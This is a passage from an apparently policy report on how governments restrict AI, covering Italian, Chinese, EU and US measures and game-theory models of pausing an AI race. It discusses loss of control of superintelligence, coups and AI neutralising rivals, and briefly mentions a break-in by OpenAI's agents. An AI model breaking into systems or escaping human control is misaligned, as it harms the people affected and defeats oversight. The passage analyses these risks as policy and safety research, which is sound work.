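The Garante had less success when it tried to punish OpenAI for past conduct. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for failing to report a data breach to the regulator. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 over a jurisdictional dispute, without examining the alleged violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The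 four-week suspension in 2023 therefore changed more about ChatGPT than the fine did.

### Political control in China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the service to the public.

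A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

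The official reasons include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology. Some of the rules protect users from harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. But the political tests are among the most exacting parts of the system, and they would be pointless if consumer protection were the only aim. The same standard also advises companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Chinese officials were evidently aware of the risk of losing control of AI by then, but they set no pass mark for it.

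China later extended the system by requiring companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video from 1 September 2025. A version of the technical standard became a national standard that November. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first Chinese law of its rank to include a provision on AI. Under that provision, the state promises to support basic research and computing infrastructure and to monitor risks more closely. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, partly out of concern about emotional dependence.

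The 2023 measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An exemption that wide makes much more sense if officials worry about what citizens read than if they worry about a system escaping from the laboratory building it.

### Electricity, land and tax breaks

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres used around 7 per cent of its electricity. It lifted the halt in January 2022 and has since released capacity in batches to operators that meet efficiency standards. Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators in November 2021 to consider whether the local network could cope before connecting a data centre. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then in effect closed the Dublin area to new data centres until 2028. In February 2022, the Dutch government halted permits for "hyperscale"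 data centres, meaning those above 10 hectares and 70 megawatts. It has since made the restriction permanent, except in two areas.

All three governments acted before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were almost certainly not trying to slow the current AI boom. Their rules apply equally to data centers full of AI chips and those that store personal photos.

The American votes of 3 November 2026 came after years of AI-driven construction, but the reported motives are similar. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. Giella's higher figure, 46 of 47, may include local votes from earlier in the year.

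These measures varied a good deal in legal force. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes outright bans, caps on megawatts, referendums on the zoning of single sites, and advisory questions. Advisory votes don't bind developers as bans do, so the near-unanimous result is better evidence of public feeling than of how much construction will stop.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the ballot results to worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

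Another grievance is that residents pay for the industry through their taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes this resentment in Texas, where the sales tax exemption for data centres will cost a projected $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". Ending the exemption, as Senator-elect James Talarico has proposed, would address that complaint without stopping construction. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa went further during the campaign and asked the sitting governor for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

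Some people surely voted against a data centre because they dislike or fear AI, but ballots don't record motives. A resident who expects AI to escape human control has as much reason to vote for a megawatt cap as one who expects a higher electricity bill.

### Government devices and code-breaking research

Several governments have barred their staff from using DeepSeek because they fear the Chinese state could obtain whatever officials type into the chatbot. On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove the company's products from government systems and devices, citing an unacceptable security risk. Taiwan had barred its public agencies from using DeepSeek a few days earlier, and the Czech government followed in July. An Australian civil servant can still use DeepSeek on a personal phone, so the ban does little to shelter other AI companies from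 Chinese competition.

In December 2026, the New York Times reported a much more unusual measure. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. These accounts mention no law or formal order.

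*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

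The companies did not mention a request or a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they probably would not have done if they had happily agreed to stop.

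The NSA then disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The Times and VandeHei both relied on unnamed sources, so the request remains a credible but contested report.

If the NSA did ask for a pause, it could have had two reasons. A pause would protect internet users until they had moved to newer encryption, and it would preserve the agency's lead in code-breaking. The first reason would no longer apply once users had moved, so if the request stayed in place after that, that would suggest the NSA wanted to keep its lead.

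### How to tell a stated motive from a working one

A stated motive is the reason a government gives for a restriction, and a working motive is the one that actually shapes it. They can differ because some reasons are easier to defend in public. A government that wants to help a local company, for example, may find it convenient to talk about privacy. Three questions help to tell the motives apart:

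- Who pays? If a rule burdens foreign companies while domestic ones cause the same harm freely, the government is probably protecting its own industry.
- Who is exempt? An exemption for someone who can cause the same harm reveals an interest that the government ranks above preventing it.
- What happens when the stated harm recedes? A sincere restriction should then loosen. If it stays, some other motive may be supporting it, though officials also leave old rules in place out of habit.

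Italy's orders are a good test of motive because the Garante used the same legal power against an American company and a Chinese one. Both orders hurt foreign companies, but Italy had no chatbot of its own that could have gained much from their absence. The ChatGPT order was temporary and ended once OpenAI had met the main conditions, even though the Garante was still investigating. This is strong evidence that privacy was the actual motive in 2023.

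The motive for the DeepSeek order is harder to judge. The Garante imposed a "definitive" limit this time, and one of its findings concerned data storage in China, so hostility to China may have played a part. But DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied to it, while OpenAI had offered to cooperate, and that difference alone could explain the harsher order.

DeepSeek has since cooperated more with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which was investigating whether it warned users clearly enough about false answers. The company promised changes and faces a fine of up to €10 million if it doesn't make them (The Star, *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*, 2026). Those promises don't fix the privacy violations. If DeepSeek met the conditions that OpenAI met and the Garante still refused to let it return, that would suggest the Garante had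 a motive besides privacy. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 but allowed them again in April, after the company had changed its privacy policy.

The evidence on the AI Act is more mixed. The Act applies to any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). Since most of the largest models are American or Chinese, foreign developers bear much of the cost of the rules for systemic risk, which could look like protection for Mistral, the French AI company. But in at least one case, the wish for a national champion was a reason to loosen the rules. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes France promoting Mistral at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 while President Macron courted investors with a promise to "simplify" EU regulations.

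The exemptions are stronger evidence against the official account. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company runs them. Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of their talks, according to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog.

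The post argues that the exemption went against earlier EU case law, which would mean that lawmakers exempted more than they had to. That argument undermines one defence of the exemption, which is that the EU had no choice because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

A military AI system that escaped control would endanger people at least as much as a civilian one, so the exemption is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act's main motive is fear of losing control. It is also hard to reconcile with the stated concern for rights, since an intelligence service can violate a citizen's privacy more thoroughly than most employers can. However, the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military or security purposes, so a company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry still owes the civilian duties for the version it sells to the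 public.

Neither harm has receded since 2024, yet the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The delay suggests that lawmakers now give more weight to the cost of compliance than they did when they passed the AI Act. They did not postpone the duties for the largest models, and they tightened the law on sexual deepfakes after such images became widespread. The restrictions most likely reflect a real concern for rights and safety, but one that gives way to national security and sometimes to business interests.

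### Which measures slow development?

Most of these restrictions limit what companies may offer or what people may use. A device ban that requires deleting an app in Canberra, for example, has no direct effect on a training run in Hangzhou. China's registration rules can delay a public launch and make developers spend time on political testing, but a company may build a more capable model without passing the assessment first. Article 5 of the AI Act likewise applies when a company sells a system or somebody uses it.

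Privacy law affects development a little more because training needs data. Italy's Garante made OpenAI change its legal ground for training on users' conversations and give people a right to object. This let people keep their data out of future models, but OpenAI could still train on the data of everyone who didn't object.

Governments limit data centres mostly because of concerns about electricity and land, but the limits can also slow AI development by restricting compute. Their effect depends on where they apply. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands are not home to the leading developers, and much of the capacity they turned away would have served cloud storage and other ordinary computing. The American measures could matter more, since most frontier companies are American, but the measures cover only a few dozen places. How much they slow development depends on whether developers can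 build elsewhere.

The reported cryptography request is the only measure here aimed directly at research inside a frontier laboratory, and it would slow only one line of work. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the United States already restricts frontier AI more than is apparent from its published laws. The officials involved have not explained their reasons, so concern about loss of control could have motivated some of those decisions.

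The AI Act's duties for the largest models fall between limits on use and limits on development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the Act's threshold or will cross it, so this duty can apply before training ends. The required testing and security measures cost money and may delay a launch. If a model proves dangerous enough, the Commission can demand that its provider withdraw it from the European market, but an American company could keep running the model at home and train its successor there.

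## When does it pay a state to stop while its rival continues?

A state gains by stopping alone when the danger it removes outweighs the advantage it gives its rival. In game-theory models of the AI race, this is rarely true for a state that is level with its rival and almost never true for one that is behind. A state that is ahead has a much better case if it pauses temporarily, uses the time to make AI safer, and resumes before its rival catches up.

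### The argument that a lone halt never pays

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual objection to stopping, which it summarises as the claim that if we do not build AGI, somebody else will, probably China, and that would be worse. This reasoning makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

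*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of an AI race in which competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or at an accelerated speed that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control or a new weapon of mass destruction.

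Suppose the rival accelerates. A country that holds back expects xA + (1 − x)B − c, and a country that accelerates too expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The loss c is the same in both cases, so in this model holding back alone leaves the country worse off by (0.5 − x)(A − B), however much it fears a catastrophe. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the difference is 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 1 or 1,000.

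Fear does matter if the rival holds back. Accelerating would then create a new danger, and a country will refrain if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is then stable, although mutual acceleration remains stable too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared fear can support cooperation, but only if each country can check that the other is keeping its word. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

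The finding that it does not pay to stop alone assumes that one reckless country is exactly as dangerous as two. If each programme instead carries its own risk, stopping one lowers the total risk, so a state that fears disaster may have a reason to stop first.

In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, both countries earn returns until AGI arrives. The harm from catastrophe still cancels out when the rival accelerates, so a country would hold back alone only if slower development earned it more money in the meantime. This could happen, since a company that spends less on research can use more of its chips to serve customers.

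### How much fear a lone pause requires

Roussel and colleagues change the assumption behind the RAND result. In their model, the winner's own caution determines the risk that superintelligence escapes control. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, which is slower than racing but can still win. Catastrophe follows 15 per cent of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused.

A state should pause against a racing rival if

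C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of a safe win. If C is 2, the catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.
- s is the chance that a state which races and wins keeps control of what it has built. It is 0.85 in the example below.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a rival whose AI stays under control receives 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
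- P is the state's chance of winning if both states race. It equals 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the state's lead in capability, negative for a follower.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a given lead is worth.
- B equals (1 − s)/σ and represents the speed a state gains by cutting corners. The number e is about 2.718.

The term (e^B − 1)(1 − P) measures how much pausing lowers the state's chance of winning. At parity, with σ at 0.1, it is 1.74, so racing gives a 174 per cent higher chance of victory than pausing. Multiplying by sW gives the value of those extra wins, since only a share s of them would be safe. Dividing by 1 − s, the catastrophe risk that a cautious winner eliminates, compares that value with the danger a pause removes. The final −1 accounts for a second benefit of pausing, which is that any victory the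 state still wins is certain to be safe.

The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a winner-take-all race with σ = 0.1. In every row, the rival races.

| The state's position | Chance of winning if it races | Chance of winning if it pauses | Risk of catastrophe if it races | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses | C needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 18% | 15% | 12.3% | 8.9 |
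| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 15% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Follower, behind by 0.2 | 12% | 3% | 15% | 14.6% | 16.4 |

If the evenly matched state races, it has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win (50 per cent multiplied by 0.85). If it pauses, that chance falls to about 18.2 per cent. Pausing gives up 24.3 percentage points of safe victory to remove 2.74 points of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a win is good. At that threshold, the state would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of safe victory and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

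If the rival pauses too, the threshold for an evenly matched state falls to 1.6. The state's own racing would then be the only source of danger, so it would remove all 12.3 points of risk by refraining.

The leader keeps a good chance of winning even after it slows down, and because it will probably win, its caution has the most effect on what happens to everyone. A follower's caution hardly matters because the follower probably won't build the system. A follower that pauses alone gives up three-quarters of an already small chance of winning and lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point.

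### Four outcomes of the race

Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds", depending on which combinations of choices are stable:

- In Preemption, both states race. Each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. Either outcome can last once it is established.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.
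- In Safe Harmony, both pause out of self-interest.

Two evenly matched states are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Subversion cannot occur between them because their incentives are identical.

With a lead of 0.2, both states still race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses alone and the follower takes advantage by continuing to race. Above 3.6, both pause. In most of that last range, the follower would race if the leader raced, but the leader pauses regardless, and the follower then prefers to pause too. So a clear leader can pause without having to trust the follower, because pausing is worthwhile whatever the follower does.

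Critics of an American pause have in mind subversion, the outcome in which the leader stops and its rival continues. Stopping lowers the leader's chance of victory from 88 per cent to 62 in this case, but it is still the better choice because racing would carry nearly three times the risk of catastrophe.

### How far to trust the thresholds

These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a lone pause between equals from 8.9 to 2.2, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth or how to measure σ. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 8.9 to 5.9, because defeat does less harm. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge are subject to considerable uncertainty.

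In this model, a more dangerous race can weaken the case for stopping. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the threshold for pausing alone against an equal rival rises from 8.9 to about 21, because B links speed to danger. A rival that takes twice the risk also goes much faster, and the state that pauses has less than a 5 per cent chance of winning. In reality, recklessness may not speed up development as much. For example, the break-in by OpenAI's agents last summer was dangerous but didn't obviously bring superintelligence any closer.

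The result depends even more on how a pause is defined. A state that bans superintelligence outright, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, cannot win the race, so in this model its halt removes none of the danger and no value of C justifies it. This matches the RAND result. The best argument for stopping alone therefore supports careful development by a state that still expects to finish first, and it gives little support to a permanent ban.

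The lead of 0.2 is also only an index number that combines computing power, research progress and national wealth. It doesn't translate into months, so the model cannot show whether the present American lead is large enough.

### Why a six-month lead can buy a year

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a follower takes to catch up once the leader stops, and finds that this is often longer than the lead itself. A follower progresses by doing its own research and by copying the leader. After the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

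Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ (delta). If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress.

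The raw lead is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its original speed. If the raw lead is six months and u is 4, copying closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower slows down as the gap narrows, so after six months it still has 31 per cent of the original gap to cover. Covering the rest takes another six months, so the leader can pause for twelve months before the follower catches up.

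A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level, and the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by using a little under 1 per cent of its compute to improve its models. This is risky, because as the gap narrows, the leader has less time to react if the follower speeds up.

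### How large is the American lead?

Gan takes the estimate from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down. The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If the United States halted, the group thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because many of its gains come from American algorithms and from "distilling" American models (training new models on their output).

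These are the group's rough judgements. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and calculates that copying would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure is therefore not independent evidence that China depends on American work to that extent.

The simple formula shows how much hangs on that share. The table gives catch-up time in months.

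| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

So even within the estimated range for the lead, the United States might be able to halt for between four and sixteen months. If a government counted on a full year, but its lead was only four months and its rival did half of its own research, it would lose its position before the pause was half over. The follower's access to chips matters too. In a separate calculation, Gan assumes that a follower six months behind has as much research capacity as the leader and copies nothing, and finds that it catches up in 4.4 months.

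The leader can improve its position before it stops. In Gan's main scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Senator Slotkin's proposal to stop chip sales to China would mainly slow the growth of China's research capacity, so better security at American companies might extend her pause by more than the chip ban would. AI Futures Project says the companies cannot yet keep out state-backed spies. If China can steal each new model soon after an American company trains it, racing produces little lasting advantage, and the United States could end up further ahead by slowing down while it improves security.

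Another view is that the United States should build as large a lead as possible before slowing down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan relies on China not attacking before the lead becomes decisive, and on an American government that would want to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The models give Aschenbrenner some support, because in them a state with a larger lead loses less by pausing, but the lead reduces the danger only if the government uses it for safety.

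### What a year's pause could achieve

Gan then simulates the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses top human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period.

If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes, and to 27 per cent if both pause for those 12 months. On these figures, the leader can get most of the benefit of a year's pause without the rival's cooperation.

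Most of the benefit of stopping, however, depends on the leader using the pause for safety research. In the 29 per cent case, it moves all the compute it had been spending on better models into that research. By Gan's formula, a year of this reduces the danger at every later stage by nearly 90 per cent. If the leader instead uses its chips to serve customers, the risk of catastrophe is 71 per cent, barely lower than if it had kept racing.

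A mutual pause is still more valuable because it can last longer. After 12 months of pausing alone, the leader has to resume or let the follower overtake it. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent, though Gan also finds that the agreement gets harder to sustain the longer it runs.

All these low figures depend on an assumption about when the danger ends. Gan assumes that once either country reaches the final milestone, both countries' programmes stop being dangerous, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect the world from the other one. If the second country instead carries on to the same milestone with its own, less safe AI, the results are much worse:

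| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column describes a world in which the leader makes its own AI safe, wins, and then somehow neutralises its rivals' AI. Without that last step, a lone pause achieves very little. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption, since the race in their model ends when one state develops superintelligence. They list this among the model's limitations.

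Sharing safety research could make a lone pause much less risky. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the risk after a lone pause is 94 per cent, but it falls to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. This supports Rendall and colleagues' case for sharing such research.

Other inputs deserve as much suspicion. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk for the leader's programme at full speed from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which describes itself as highly uncertain. The same example supposes that careful regulation could reduce that risk to 40 per cent, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce this figure. The fall from 80 to 29 per cent therefore partly reflects the group's opinion that extra time makes AI much safer. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, a pause will achieve less. The result also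 depends on the speed of progress. When the milestones are 36 months apart instead of 18, the best lone pause begins almost 15 months in and leaves a risk of 49 per cent.

A lower global risk also doesn't guarantee that the leader is better off, because it may lose power to the follower. Gan examines this in a separate game, in which a country values survival at 1 and control over the future at a further 4. Development subtracts 0.8 from its payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent when both countries race and 20 per cent when only one does, the leader expects a payoff of 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting while the follower advances, so it races.

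If the risk of a mutual race is 80 per cent, as in the simulation, the leader's expected payoff from racing is −0.2, so waiting is better as long as it offers any chance of survival. Roussel and colleagues likewise conclude that enough fear can make it rational for a state to hold back alone. This suggests that governments that believe the frightening forecasts would behave quite differently from those that assume a moderate risk.

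### Rules that make one country safer and the world less safe

Some ways of slowing down are worse than others when a rival is racing. Gan tests a ceiling on the risk that the leader's companies may create each month, and a rule that they may use only older models for AI research. The ceiling reduces the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule reduces it to 68 per cent. But with the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the rule raises it to 87 per cent.

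The problem with both rules is that they slow the leader most towards the end, when its models are most capable and dangerous. The leader then spends longer at that stage, which gives the follower time to reach it with weaker safeguards.

Minimum allocations of compute to safety do better because they spread the delay over the whole period. If the leader uses 5 per cent of its compute for better models, 25 per cent for safety and the rest for serving customers, the global risk is 41 per cent. The leader can also reduce the risk without slowing down, by keeping its normal research budget and taking the 25 per cent for safety from compute that would have gone to customers. The global risk is then 57 per cent, far lower than if it raced, and the leader keeps its position.

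Too much delay raises the risk again. A leader that spends only 0.85 per cent of its compute on better models, and makes no extra effort on safety, barely stays ahead until it finishes. That takes nearly four years, and the global risk is 72 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the follower, which has been developing dangerous AI in the meantime.

This result is awkward for AI Futures Project, which regards a risk ceiling as the ideal rule because it would slow development near the end. But the group expects the ceiling to do more than cause delay, since a company trying to stay below it might choose a safer design or withdraw a model that misbehaved. Gan's version leaves out those responses. The harmful effect also disappears if the danger lasts until both countries finish. The global risk is then 99 per cent both with the ceiling and in an unrestrained race, and 97 per cent with the rule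 on older models. This evidence is not enough to reject either rule, but a government should at least ask what its rival will be doing during the delay.

### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous for the state that does it if two beliefs that lead people to favour the race are true. These beliefs are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

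The first danger is war. A system that gave one country a decisive advantage would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race against them. It could try to work in secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety.

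The race produces no lasting lead if the rival can steal the leader's work by spying, but if it can't, attacking the leader looks more attractive to the rival.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because gradual progress would give other countries time to respond. Such a leap would also leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control.

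The third danger is that the race destroys the democracy it is meant to defend. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were secret and hurried, the public would have little chance to prevent one.

The argument about war is probably the weakest of the three. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research, and they think many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But they think the risk of an attack would grow if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, were visibly under way.

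According to the argument about power at home, a country that refrains from building superintelligence avoids giving a few of its own citizens unlimited power, whether or not its rival also refrains. The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Gan leave out this benefit of stopping alone, but it would be worth little if a foreign government then used its own superintelligence to dominate the country.

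Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so a state does worst by stopping alone. They propose an agreement that both sides can verify, rather than a halt regardless of what the rival does.

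They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the government regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it should build. But the conclusion depends on that judgement. If Chinese developers would also lose control 10 per cent of the time, stopping carries a 2 per cent chance of loss of control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. Stopping is then the better choice if loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who believes that loss of control means human extinction could easily accept that ratio.

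Any decision to stop also depends on whether the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, at least towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. Alibaba's roadmap is evidence that China is racing, but the company's ambitions may not be government policy.

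A state's threshold for pausing is much lower if it has even partial doubt that its rival will race. In Roussel and colleagues' case of two evenly matched states, a state that is certain its rival will race pauses only if C is at least 8.9. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will pause, their formulas give a threshold of about 2.9. American policymakers who overestimate China's determination to race could therefore reject a pause that would have served their own interests. Rendall and colleagues warn that this mistake could also be self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

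## What makes governments refuse or accept restrictions?

Governments have so far refused to ban superintelligence mainly because the people who could block a ban think it would make their country weaker but not much safer. Many voters worry about AI, but their worry has mostly pushed politicians towards milder measures, such as limits on data centres and better cyber defences.

A ban has to pass a legislature and usually needs the support of a president or prime minister, so it can fail even if most citizens would welcome it. The models of the AI race leave this out, because they treat a state as a single player that weighs danger against advantage.

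### What the polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by AP-NORC on 8 October 2026, found that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

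Neither finding is about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want to stop superintelligence, or may only want their employer to change its software less often. "Somewhat or very concerned" also combines people who think about extinction every day with people who agreed it was a worry when a pollster raised it. To measure support for acting alone, a pollster would have to ask whether American companies should stop even if Chinese companies carry on.

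Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

In a Fox poll from July, 70 per cent of registered voters opposed building AI data centres in their area and 30 per cent were in favour, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a reposted Fox News story. These figures include no undecided voters, so they may make public opinion look firmer than it is, although Gallup also found 70 per cent opposed.

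Even a firm majority in favor of restricting AI changes little if its members vote on other issues. A voter who fears AI may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and a politician who expects this can safely ignore the fear. Supporters of different parties also share the worry, so it gives them no reason to switch parties unless the candidates disagree about AI.

### What the midterms and the money show

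The November 2026 midterms did not test support for a superintelligence ban. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill only two months earlier, and the local measures that voters backed almost everywhere were about data centres. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after asking for a moratorium on data centres there, but Democrats did well nationally that year, so her victory is weak evidence that her call for a moratorium won votes.

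People who oppose data centres don't always support a national halt. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, chairs Humans First, a conservative movement against new data centres. Her group wants local people to decide whether companies can build near them, but it opposes blanket moratoriums. She told Fox that policymakers must make sure "China doesn't win the AI race".

The Trump administration has offered voters a way to address electricity costs without restricting AI development. Companies that join its Ratepayer Protection Pledge must pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centres need, instead of passing the cost on to customers. According to the White House, the pledge now covers about 80 per cent of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses. If the pledge works, people who mainly worried about their bills will have less reason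 to support a moratorium.

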